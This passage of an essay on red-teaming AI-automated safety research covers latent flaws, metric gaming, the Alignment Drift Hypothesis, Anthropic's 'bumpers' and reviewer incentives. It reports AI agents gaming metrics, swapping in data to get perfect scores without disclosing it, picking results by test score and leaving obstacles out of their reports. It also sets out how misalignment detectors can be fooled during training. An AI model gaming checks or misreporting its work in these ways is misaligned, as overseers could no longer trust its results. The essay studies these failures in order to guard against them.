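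Finally, the model gives every flaw the same chance of discovery. In practice, reviewers tend to find the easy ones first, and there may be some that no reviewer can find. Suppose these make up 7% of new flaws, a share borrowed from research on flaws that every reviewer missed. Their number grows by 0.21 per round, to about 4.2 after 20 rounds, however often people check. With the independent red team, about 1.5 findable flaws remain at any time, so from the eighth round on, most latent flaws are unfindable. From then on, repeating the review more often would barely help, and only a different method of review could bring the number down.

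### Why a flawed metric does more harm than a flawed result

The model gives every flaw the same weight, but some flaws affect far more of the later work than others. A run in Fei and colleagues' collection shows how a flawed result spreads. An agent measuring the errors of weather forecasts repaired one part of a formula but did not update another, so the program divided by the wrong number. The agent reported an average error of 37.9 metres in the height of a pressure level, instead of about 26.9. The slip inflated the errors of all the forecasts by the same factor, about 1.41, so the ranking of the forecasting systems was still right and nothing looked wrong.

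If a later team calculated its own error correctly and compared it with the reported 37.9 metres, it would seem to have improved the forecast by 29%, even if it had changed nothing. This would be drift, but its effect would be limited, because teams that never use the figure would be unaffected and recalculating it would correct the comparison for the rest.

A flawed metric does more harm than a wrong number in a published table because later researchers try to improve their scores on the metric, which enlarges the flaw's effect. Suppose researchers test forty training methods and keep the one with the best score. Part of each method's score comes from real improvement and part from exploiting a flaw in the metric. If the two parts are unrelated and vary equally across methods, then on average half of the winner's lead comes from the flaw. Testing four hundred methods would produce a higher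 top score, and on average half of the larger lead would still come from the flaw.

Like a shared theory, a shared metric can make studies by different teams wrong in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents design the metrics too, any flaw in a metric will pass into all the research that optimises for it.

Fei and colleagues found that AI agents used metrics that did not reflect the research goal in 68.1% of runs. One task required a measure of how far a set of predictions was from the truth. The agent calculated carefully and even corrected one of its own assumptions about the data, but it measured how much the use of digital technology differed between smaller and larger British firms, and reported a gap of 24 percentage points. Few of the tasks concerned AI safety. Because 70 of the 100 tasks supplied no metric, the 68.1% figure mainly reflects how agents behave when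 they have to choose one.

The other 30 tasks supplied a metric, but some agents still raised their score without doing the work. One was supposed to learn the solution to an equation from training data, but it never opened the data and copied the exact solution from the task description. Its error was close to zero, so a reviewer who looked only at the score would have had no reason to object.

Flawed results can also reach later work through training data. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes how a model trained on a mistaken finding could carry it into new hypotheses and experimental designs. This would be hard to trace because no citation would lead back to the paper with the error. Replication by an AI system with the same architecture might only repeat the mistake.

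### Selection for methods that pass

Selection by a metric can act on research methods as well as results. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Careful labs work more slowly and get fewer false positives. Journals accept new findings only if they are positive. The labs that publish the most are the most likely to produce new labs, which copy their methods with small random changes. Nobody in the simulation cheats or deliberately lowers their standards.

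In one version of the simulation, careful labs wrongly confirm 5% of the false hypotheses they test, and careless labs 20%. One new hypothesis in ten is assumed to be true. The formulas then imply that a careless lab publishes about two and a half times as many new findings as a careful one, and that about 69% of the careless lab's findings are false, compared with 36% of the careful lab's. When labs could evolve, they became almost as careless as the model allowed.

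Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat each other's studies, under conditions that should have favoured good methods. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned it. The labs' level of care still collapsed, and the decline slowed but did not stop when half of all studies were replications. Some careless labs were lucky and never had a finding fail to replicate. They also published the most, so the next labs copied them.

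The simulation simplifies science a great deal, but it fits a real pattern. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect that was really there. The figure did not improve over those five decades, although statisticians had warned about the problem since 1962.

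A follow-up model, *The natural selection of good science* (2020), is more hopeful. Replication alone again failed to produce good science, but it helped good methods survive when researchers also had theory to guide them. Labs that could choose how much to replicate did little or none. When a policy fixed the rate, good science survived from a much wider range of starting conditions. A red team differs in that it can question a study's assumptions as well as repeat it, but the result still favours making red-team rounds compulsory, since researchers who compete on output have little reason to ask for them.

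### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

The same kind of selection may act on AI models. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at every step, as long as their metrics are fixed and unreliable. Developers remove the misalignment they can detect at each step, but the rest accumulates, like the unfindable flaws in the model of research.

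Their first toy model is a population of 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has two traits, which are its probability of becoming misaligned at each step and whether its misalignment would be detectable. After every step, the developers replace the misaligned agents they can detect with aligned agents whose traits come from the surviving population. Misaligned agents they can't detect stay in the population.

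Alignment declined more slowly than one might expect, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Detectable agents that change quickly are soon caught, so the population fills up with agents that change slowly. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents take more than 10 steps to change, and after 20 steps, more than 20. The slow decline depends on having enough slow-changing agents at the start. With fewer of them, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

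The second toy model imitates gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network by many small adjustments. It has four adjustable numbers: the model's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures alignment. Training rewards capability plus the detector's reading, which is

min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

Training also occasionally makes the model slightly less aligned. With a bias of 10 points, a model that is 80% aligned appears 90% aligned. Once the bias reaches 50 points, a model that is only half aligned appears fully aligned, and training no longer corrects it.

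In the simulation, the bias rose and alignment fell, partly because the detector's reports were noisy. Whenever the detector wrongly reported misalignment, training could raise the score by making the detector more lenient. Correct reports also raised the bias, because training responded to them only partly by improving alignment. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for fooling the detector, on the grounds that fooling it might damage abilities the model needs, alignment no longer fell to zero.

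Both models show that the hypothesis could be true under certain conditions, but not that real systems meet them. Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that random changes should destroy misalignment that stays hidden from every test, just as they might be expected to destroy alignment, because both are very specific states. The hypothesis holds only if hidden misalignment is much more common than alignment among a model's possible states, and if there is a path from one to the other that does not hurt performance. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of either claim.

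The cited evidence is mixed. Earlier research found that agents' goals can shift while the agents are running, that further training on harmless data can undo alignment training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, produced mostly benign reasoning. Most known cases of misalignment looked like characters from the training text or like behaviour that training had directly rewarded.

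Clymer and colleagues' own small experiment was inconclusive. They trained two models on ordinary instruction-following data and measured how often the models chose to break the law to gain or keep power. Llama 3 70B hardly changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. They concluded that the hypothesis was probably false for the AI agents of the time but might fit more powerful ones better. They also thought that, even if the hypothesis were true, the effect might be too slow to cause trouble, provided that developers keep improving their detectors.

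### Red teams that repeat the same tests

This kind of selection may affect research review more than the models that Clymer and colleagues had in mind. Their hypothesis depends on models having hidden misalignment, which may not exist. Ordinary mistakes occur regularly in research, and a fixed set of tests will always miss some of them.

We can use the model of latent flaws to compare two red teams that each catch half of what ordinary reviewers miss in the first round. One looks at the work afresh in every round and has an even chance of catching any given flaw, so about 1.6 latent flaws remain in the long run. The other runs the same tests in every round. These tests always catch certain kinds of flaw, which make up half of the total, and never catch the rest. This leaves 3.5 latent flaws in the long run, more than twice as many, and only the ordinary reviewers ever remove any of them.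 A trial with planted errors in round one would find the same detection rate for both teams.

Authors may also adapt to the red team. Developers might train AI authors on its findings, or keep only the agents whose work passes. Either way, the authors would make fewer of the mistakes that the tests catch, which helps as long as other mistakes do not replace them. But if the authors still made three mistakes per round, all of kinds that the tests miss, the number of latent flaws would return to 7, the same as with no red team. By then the red team would be reporting no flaws, and people could easily take that as proof that the research had improved.

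## How a red-team round is run and its findings settled

A red-team round has ten steps, from saving a fixed copy of the work to deciding whether the next research round may start. It involves the author, the red team, the arbiter and an organiser, who keeps the records and enforces the rules. Researchers have tested some of the steps, while others are based on reasoning alone.

| Step | Who does it | What supports it |
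|---|---|---|
| Freeze the work | Organiser | Reasoning |
| List the claims the next round will rely on | Future users of the result, with the author | Reasoning |
| Hand over the workflow artifacts | Author | A controlled comparison |
| Assign the attack | Organiser | Mostly reasoning |
| Collect specific findings | Red team | Some evidence from AI reviewers |
| Answer the findings | Author | Some evidence on why experts disagree |
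| Rule on the findings | Arbiter | Evidence on how well people and models judge research direction |
| Repair | Author | Mostly reasoning |
| Recheck the repair | Red team | Reasoning and one suggestive case |
| Decide whether the next round may start | Organiser | Reasoning |

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) is the closest thing to a working example. In five consecutive runs, an AI agent built on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose its own research question, did the study on a laptop and wrote it up. The topics were mostly environmental, such as mapping wetlands from satellite data. Another OpenAI model criticised the candidate questions before the main study, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the draft. The runs had no arbiter, and nobody checked the final versions against the records.

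### Freezing the work and listing its claims

The organiser starts by saving a read-only copy of the paper, code, data and logs. Otherwise the author might keep improving the work during the review, and the red team would report flaws in a version that no longer exists. The arbiter could not then tell a false finding from one the author had already fixed. The next round might also build on a version nobody had reviewed.

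In Fujimura's runs, the agent marked its draft in version-control software, and the reviewer worked on a copy. The agent also had to file its plans before running the experiments, so the reviewer could check whether it had followed them. Someone other than the draft's author should also keep a record. In three of the five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after the software condensed its conversation, and it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. This did no harm, but Fujimura had to take all the times from separate records.

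The next step is to list the claims that later work will rely on. Without a list, the red team may attack whatever is easiest and never reach the claim that matters. In the invented example of the honesty test, the first paper correctly reports that a model told the truth in 82% of 500 tasks, but the team in round two relies on the claim that a model with a higher score is more honest. The paper may never state this, so the people who plan to use a result should help write the list. The list should also include premises inherited from earlier rounds, because they may have gone unquestioned since they first passed review.

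It helps to record how well supported each claim is. Fujimura's agents marked some claims as exploratory, which in research usually means the analysis was not planned before the results came in. Of the 83 claims in the five final papers, 54 were marked this way, so a later team that treated all 83 as equally well supported would be relying mostly on the weaker, exploratory ones.

### What the red team gets to see

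Of the ten steps, handing over the workflow artifacts has the best evidence. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested whether an AI auditor could spot methodological flaws in projects by two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Half of the projects had the flaw in question, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code.

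An experiment in a 2025 preprint by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah shows how a manuscript can omit a flaw in the research. AI research systems had to learn a hidden rule for sorting sequences of coloured shapes, a task invented for the study so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs.

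In those runs, the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated, rather than looking at the answers. It did not always disclose this in its papers. Someone who read only the paper would see a perfect score on a named dataset, but the code would show that the data had changed.

The preprint also gives results for each type of flaw, from an earlier version of the audit. Access helped most with data leakage, in which test data gets into training. The auditor's accuracy on this flaw rose from 45.5% to 80%, probably because the mistake is visible in the code. Access helped least with poor choices of benchmark, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.5%. Even with full access, the auditor wrongly objected to the benchmarks in 42% of the projects where the choice was sound. A reviewer can see in the files which benchmark an author picked but still has to judge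 whether it was a good one.

These figures probably overstate the auditor's ability. Its instructions described the flaw it was looking for, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, whereas a red team usually has to find flaws that nobody has described to it. But the preprint's auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and current models may do better. The advantage of access should remain, because no reviewer can learn about a discarded experiment from a manuscript that leaves it out.

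The red team needs the raw records because the author's account of them may be incomplete. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Trehan and Chopra recommend checking every stage of automated research against raw data and logs instead of a model's interpretation of them. The logs can be far too long for a person to read, so Luo and colleagues suggest using AI to help audit them.

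### Criticism before and after the experiments

The organiser assigns each claim on the list to a named reviewer, who tries to show that it is false. Without these assignments, all the reviewers may check the statistics and assume that someone else has rerun the code. At least one reviewer should follow the whole argument, since its parts may each be sound but not fit together.

Two details of Fujimura's procedure may make the attack more independent. The critic sees the candidate questions without the author's scores, which would reveal the author's preference. Before examining the results, the reviewer writes down a prediction based on the title and the question. If the prediction is right, the design may have made that result likely from the start. This weakness was common in the five studies. In 19 of 20 reviews of the final papers, outside AI reviewers judged that the study's set-up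 partly determined its main answer.

Criticism before the main study can still change what the author measures. Fujimura's critic raised 21 to 26 points per run, and the agent adopted 89 of the 119 at least in part. The criticism changed the measurements or comparisons in every run. For a study of crop diversity in Switzerland, the agent had planned to calibrate and validate its method with the same map. The validation could not have revealed errors in the map, because they would have affected both steps. After the critique, the agent used farmers' declarations of what they had planted.

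The critic never changed which question the agent chose, partly because of the rules. The agent could rescore its candidates after the critique, but it could not accept or reject one because of the critic's ranking or because the critic had proposed a new topic. Five runs with the same author model are also weak evidence of how other authors would respond, but they do show that an author can accept most of a critic's points and still keep the original question. If that question is the wrong one for safety, the criticism may only produce a more careful answer to it. The organiser can guard against this by including the choice of question in the list of claims. In the honesty example, the list would then include the claim that the 500 tasks show how the model behaves when it has real work to do.

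After the experiments, the red team can rerun the study and check whether the conclusions follow. Fujimura's reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five runs, and most of its leading findings concerned how the numbers were interpreted. It rated only one of its 40 findings critical, in a study of whether satellite data help to match wetlands with similar water patterns. As a planned control, the agent had repeated the analysis with scrambled data, which changed the results about as much as the real data did. Before seeing the data, the agent had written a rule for qualifying such a result, but it didn't follow the rule and still presented an improvement in the abstract.

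These reviews took 20 to 73 minutes, while the drafts had taken 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work. Delay is therefore a weak reason to skip such a review, although human reviewers would need longer.

### What counts as a finding

In a useful finding, the red team names the claim it disputes, cites a place in the files and explains how the claim would change. Where possible, it also describes a rerun that would prove the point. In the honesty example, the red team would cite the folder's name and report the score from a rerun with a neutral name. "The evidence is limited" is not a useful finding, because the author cannot refute it and the arbiter cannot confirm it.

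Findings also need to affect the decision. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers noted problems with the papers' integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

A red team can avoid this contradiction if it gives no overall score and instead rates each finding by its effect on the listed claims. A finding is critical if it would invalidate a claim that the next round needs, and minor if it would leave every listed claim unchanged. A problem with a folder's name can therefore be more serious than an ugly mistake in an unused appendix.

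### The author's answer

The author then accepts or disputes each finding, without changing the frozen copy. Some objections will be misunderstandings. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton recorded AI safety researchers discussing why they had rated research proposals differently. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in another 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. An author could clear up many such disputes in a few minutes. Without the author's answer, a false finding could lead someone to change something that was right.

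An author may also accept criticism too easily. Fujimura's agents fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11. That may have been the right response to all 40, but an AI author trained to win approval might accept a mistaken criticism and damage sound work. The arbiter should therefore look at every critical finding, including those the author accepts.

### Who can settle a dispute

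If the author makes the final ruling, as in Fujimura's runs, a flaw the author does not understand may remain. If the red team makes the ruling, nobody checks its mistakes. The Red Team Challenge, a 2020 trial of paid criticism, had a neutral arbiter make the ruling.

Many disputes can be settled with little judgement. If the author denies that the folder's name matters, the arbiter can order a rerun with a neutral name. An AI system could handle much of this work, including checking whether a paper matches its code and its original plan. A rerun will not settle disputes about the direction of the research, such as whether a test measures anything important or whether a line of work deserves another round.

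Baig and colleagues built TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) to test judgement of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, starting from questions behind 93 human-written proposals. Ten safety researchers scored Claude's proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one of these researchers scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence, and a model has to pick the one that the researcher preferred.

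The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussions. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

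If a model arbitrates disputes, its ruling might depend on whose argument came first. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. An organiser can present each dispute in both orders and set aside any ruling that changes with the order.

The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, even though the instructions told judges not to focus on this. This second bias is harder to correct. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A model with this bias might side with an author who did exactly what the brief asked, even when the red team objects that the brief was wrong.

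TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be mistaken about which research is worth doing. The 77% also applies only to pairs for which one researcher had a clear preference. Agreement was 68% when the researcher was strongly confident but the scores could be closer together. Over all the judgements, it was 53% before discussion and 49% after, which is no better than chance. Discussion did not increase overall agreement, though it seems to have made the experts' confident judgements more reliable. A single human arbiter could therefore also do badly on a close question.

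A panel may help. If three people each agree with the expert label 77% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will agree with it about 87% of the time. Three independent judges at 60% would reach only 65%, and three copies of one model would gain even less because they tend to make the same mistakes.

A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and the models answered without searching the web. An arbiter in a real dispute would have more time and could examine the files. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, but none of the four other models tested this way improved consistently. The test also did not ask anyone to rule on a specific criticism with both sides' arguments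 available, which may be easier.

For now, it makes sense to let AI systems settle disputes that can be resolved by a rerun or by comparing documents, and to leave research direction to a panel of people. Liu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar division for scientific publishing, in which AI agents check that the protocol, artifacts and claims are consistent and human panels judge significance.

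If the panel cannot reach a confident majority, the arbiter should record the dispute as unresolved. Experiments can test some of these disputes. In the TASTE discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and more data would not necessarily settle those.

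### Patch, return or stop

Once the arbiter confirms a serious finding, the author can patch the flaw and continue, or the project can return to its last sound round or stop.

Patching takes the least work. It suits a flaw that has a known cause and hasn't influenced later choices. For example, an author can correct a wrong number and recalculate whatever used it, or rewrite an abstract that claims too much.

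In the honesty example, this is not enough. After round two, renaming the folder would correct the winning method's score, but the researchers chose that method from forty variants because it did best on the faulty test. Another variant might produce a more honest model, so they have to return to the end of round one and compare all forty again on the repaired test. The number of later decisions that depended on a flaw matters much more than how easy the flaw is to fix.

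Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) applies the same idea to training models. Developers would build several largely independent tests for misalignment and run them at various points in training. If a test found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, for example by reading the training logs or testing earlier versions of the model, then rewind the training as far as necessary and try again using what they had learned.

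The proposal depends on the uncertain hypothesis that this process will reach a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic limits the plan to early systems of roughly human ability, and accepts that each return may mean discarding large parts of an expensive training run.

In research, the last sound round is the latest one whose claims still hold without the flawed result. The list of claims helps the team find that round because it records what each later round relied on. If the flaw is in a test, the team must fix the test before repeating the work. Anthropic makes a similar exception for warnings that cast doubt on the bumpers themselves.

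Returning can become a habit, so a project also needs a rule for stopping. Anthropic would change plans if its attempts repeatedly failed in consistent ways, and would try to explain why alignment did not seem tractable, but it doesn't specify how many failures that would take. An organiser could set a limit, such as two returns for the same cause, before anyone has invested enough to argue for one more. A project should also stop if no feasible test could show that its central claim is false, because another round would add no evidence. Stopping here means no longer relying on the claim. In the honesty example, the developers would keep agent N+1 under close supervision, and research on other methods could continue.

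### How repeated patching wears out a test

It may seem safe to keep patching as long as the work has to pass the test again each time. But each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a test misses one flawed version in ten, and none of the author's patches works. The first version has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The test is as good as it was at the start, but a pass now means much less. The author may also learn from each failure what the test reacts to. If training favours whatever passes, a model might stop reacting to the folder's name and start recognising the test from the wording of its tasks.

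Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says its size depends on the number and quality of the tests. It thinks developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously weakening a full set of well-made bumpers, but a handful of repetitions could lead to failure if there are only two or three tests and some bad luck.

The hopeful estimate assumes that the tests miss flaws independently. If six independent tests each miss one flawed version in ten, all six would miss the same version roughly once in a million. Even after a thousand failed patches, the chance that at least one flawed version had passed would be about 0.1%. But if 1% of flawed versions have some property that hides them from all six tests, that chance would be 63% after a hundred attempts and close to certainty after a thousand. The estimate therefore depends on whether the tests share a blind spot, and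 passing all six does not rule that out.

An organiser can limit the damage by reporting the number of attempts alongside the result and keeping one test that the author never sees. That test loses much of its value once its result has guided a repair, so the next attempt needs a new one.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues gives direct evidence for keeping it hidden. They gave each automated research system five versions of a project and let it choose which to report. They then swapped the test scores so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that version nearly half the time, though it had never done so before the swap. Its selection step had access to the test scores and used them, which required no intent to cheat.

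### Rechecking the repair and opening the next round

The red team should first repeat the demonstration that exposed the problem, and then examine everything the repair changed, because a repair can introduce new flaws. It helps to include someone who did not report the original problem, because the person who did may look only for that problem.

The Swiss crop study suggests why this step matters. The agent had switched to farmers' declarations to avoid checking its method against the source used to calibrate it. But the reviewer of the draft found that one database of declarations served as both the truth and the labels for auditing it, which is close to the original problem. The final paper states that it treats the declarations as perfectly repeatable. Fujimura reports that no further review took place within the runs. The outside reviewers who scored the final papers could not check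 the repairs against the records, which they did not have.

Finally, the organiser marks each claim on the list as standing, narrowed, withdrawn or unresolved. The next round may rely on claims that stand, and on narrowed ones in their new form. It can start while some claims are unresolved, provided nobody uses them as premises. In the wetland study, the agent withdrew its main claim and wrote that it had not established any improvement due to the satellite data. Another team could still use the code and the maps, but it would have no reason to assume that the satellite data help.

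A report with no findings is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's bumpers proposal discusses a similar case, in which researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests need work, but failure is only weak evidence of safety because they can try only a few of the many possible misaligned models. The organiser should therefore record which claims the red team attacked, how long it spent on each and, if there were planted errors, how many it caught, and should list any claim that nobody attacked as unresolved.

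## Incentives for human red teams

When a red team reports no flaws, the organiser usually doesn't know whether its members searched hard or hardly looked. The organiser has to recruit qualified people, get them to search hard, and keep their reports honest. A payment that solves one of these problems can make another worse. A generous flat fee attracts people but gives them no reason to keep searching once their report looks respectable. A large bonus for each flaw encourages them to search, but also to report things that aren't flaws.

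### What a bonus has to cover

Suppose a reviewer can either skim a project or search it thoroughly. The thorough search costs $2,000 more in time and turns up three more valid flaws. If money is all that matters to the reviewer, a bonus of *b* dollars per valid finding makes the thorough search worthwhile when

3b > 2,000

so the bonus must exceed about $667. The flat fee does not enter the calculation, because the reviewer gets it either way.

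Suppose earlier rounds have halved the number of flaws left. The thorough search takes just as long but finds only 1.5 more flaws on average, so the bonus must exceed about $1,333. If the organiser keeps paying $700, a reviewer who searched thoroughly in the first round now has reason to skim. The number of findings then falls both because there are fewer flaws and because the reviewer is looking less carefully, and the organiser can't tell how much of the drop is due to each.

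The organiser can offer a higher bonus per flaw without paying more in total. If the skim finds two flaws and the thorough search five, the organiser pays about $3,333 at the lowest bonus that works. When the number of flaws halves, that bonus doubles, so the total stays the same. But the reviewer's risk grows. After three halvings, a thorough search finds 0.625 flaws on average. If flaws turn up independently, it finds none about 54% of the time, and the reviewer has spent $2,000 worth of extra time for no bonus. Many people would turn down such an offer even if the average pay were fair.

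Competition between reviewers raises the required bonus further. If only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and a reviewer is first only half the time, the bonus has to double again. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security holes in software, have a version of this problem. Researchers tend to leave older programmes for new ones, and discoveries in the older ones slow down even though later bugs pay more on average. Assigning each claim to a named reviewer avoids some of the duplicated work.

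### Planted errors as a reward for searching

Planted errors can restore the reward when real flaws become rare. Suppose the organiser adds errors to the red team's copy so that a thorough search finds three that a skim would miss. After three halvings, the thorough search also finds 0.375 more real flaws than the skim, for a total of 3.375 extra finds. A bonus of about $593 is then enough, compared with $5,333 without planted errors. The bonus never has to exceed $667, however rare real flaws become.

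The organiser has to pay the same for planted errors as for real ones, since reviewers can't tell them apart while they search. If the organiser pays $600 per error, a thorough reviewer would earn $1,800 for planted errors and $375 on average for real ones. Most of the money would therefore pay for effort, which is reasonable if a careful search is worth paying for even when it finds no real errors.

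Planted errors also measure vigilance. When a reviewer reports no real flaws, the organiser has some reason to believe the report if the reviewer caught seven of eight planted errors, but very little if the reviewer caught only one. The organiser could drop the bonus per flaw and pay the full fee to anyone who catches enough of the planted errors. Reviewers would then gain nothing by padding their reports with weak objections.

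People may also become less attentive when what they are looking for is rare, whatever they earn. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and to test them. Reviewing a research project is slower and less repetitive than scanning images, so the effect may be smaller there.

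Planting errors takes skilled work. To plant the telltale folder name in the invented honesty test, an organiser would have to rerun all 500 tasks under that name, or the logs would not match the code. An error planted without this work leaves mismatches that a natural error would not, and reviewers may learn to look for them. Reviewers also spend hours on planted errors that nobody needed to find. To keep planted errors out of the next research round, the organiser has to put them in a separate copy and keep a complete list.

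Planting errors can also damage trust. A reviewer who spends a day proving an error, then learns that the organiser planted it, may feel tricked. The author may not want an altered version of the work in circulation. It should help if the organiser tells everyone beforehand that some errors are planted, but not how many, and removes findings about planted errors before the author has to answer. Reviewers would lose nothing by reporting an error they suspected was planted, because they would be paid the same for it. These points rest on reasoning alone, since neither of the two trials of paid criticism described next used planted errors.

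### The Red Team Challenge

In May 2020, Lakens and Tiokhin tested whether paying people to criticise a study was practical. They ran the trial with Nicholas Coles, a psychologist, and Ruben Arslan, who served as arbiter, and describe it in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (2020). Coles and three co-authors supplied a manuscript they were ready to submit to a journal. It was about whether smiling itself makes people happier or does so only because someone has told them it will.

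Recruitment was easy. A call on social media and a blog attracted 22 people, from established scientists to a student in Brazil. The organisers picked five at random, one for each of four areas (emotion research, study design, statistics and the reproducibility of code) and a fifth as a wildcard. Each got $200 and three weeks to find errors anywhere in the project, with full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for each unique critical error they found.

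The five reviewers submitted 107 error reports. Arslan read them along with the authors' answers and recognised 18 unique critical issues, a label that covered both small and large problems. A major issue, which could invalidate a conclusion, earned $100 for charity. A minor problem with reproducing the code earned $20, and one that the authors could easily resolve earned $10. The donations totalled $660.

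Five of the issues were major. Two were unknown limitations of the experiment's central procedure. The other three were a poorly designed and described power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the participants. *Successful test with 'red team' for criticism on research plan*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Lakens's university, gives six critical errors instead of five. Five fits the payments better, since six at $100 would leave only $60 for the other twelve issues, which earned at least $10 each and so at least $120 in total.

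One of the problems, also described in Cursor, was that the people who instructed the participants knew the study's purpose, which could have influenced the results. Coles and his co-authors held back the manuscript and began a new study to deal with some of the criticisms. If they had received the criticisms before collecting their data, they could have changed the original study instead, which is a good argument for holding the review before later work begins.

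The exercise cost $1,660 in fees and donations, or $332 per major issue, not counting Arslan's and the authors' time. The reviewers spent about 12 hours each, according to Cursor, so their fee came to roughly $17 an hour. In interviews, they said the donations had not motivated them much. They liked finding errors and considered the pay decent.

This is weak evidence against bonuses in general. The reviewers could not keep the money, and the donations averaged only $132 per person. They had also volunteered for the task, so they were probably unusually keen to find errors. The trial suggests that a flat fee can be enough for such volunteers, but it provides little evidence about what would keep them searching in the tenth round of the same project, when most of the interesting flaws are gone.

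The organisers considered rewarding reviewers with co-authorship of the eventual paper but decided against it, because a reviewer's severe criticism might make the paper unpublishable and so lose them the reward. The reviewers did not think they had earned authorship, and several did not value it, given their career plans. An AI company would create the same conflict of interest if it promised red-teamers credit on a safety result, or a share in a product whose release depends on that result.

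The trial had no comparison group of ordinary reviewers, so it cannot show how many of the 18 issues they would have caught, or whether the fee, the access to files or the instruction to find errors helped the red team find them. Lakens told Cursor he was convinced that the red team had put in more time than the average peer reviewer, but he did not measure this. The only firm conclusion he and Tiokhin draw is that a red team is feasible. The manuscript's author was also one of the organisers and wanted the criticism, and authors who don't want it may be much less helpful.

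### A bounty programme for published papers

Arslan had already offered bounties for errors in his own research. He recounts in *Bug Bounty Program* that an unpaid, anonymous form for reporting errors had brought in only one submission, though it led to a published correction. In February 2024, he joined the psychologists Malte Elson and Ian Hussey in ERROR, a larger project at the University of Bern. It pays people to check influential papers, mainly in psychology, for mistakes in code, statistics and citations.

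Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes a project that pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus bonuses that rise with the severity of the errors they find, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. Authors receive 250 francs for providing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project has 250,000 francs (about $289,000) for a planned 100 reviews over four years. Payments to reviewers and authors would exceed that budget if every reviewer earned the maximum, so it is sufficient only if serious errors are fairly rare.

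That weakens the incentive to look for errors. The top bonus is about $2,900, so by itself it would repay an extra $2,000 of searching only if the reviewer had about a 70% chance of finding an error that earned it. Smaller bonuses help, but most of the incentive still depends on errors that reviewers may not expect to find. The base fee is less risky for reviewers and probably does more to attract them.

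ERROR pays authors because it needs their permission and files, a problem the Red Team Challenge did not have. By August 2024, authors had agreed for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Many never answered, and some had lost the data or could not legally share it. Those who agreed may have been unusually confident in their work, so their error rate could be lower than the field's. In a safety research programme, the organiser can require authors to hand over their files, which removes both the difficulty of getting them and this source of bias.

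The second 250 francs also give authors a small reason to argue that an error is minor. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the project decides how severe the findings are, rather than the author or the reviewer. But the project also pays the bonuses and has a limited budget. A separate arbiter would avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

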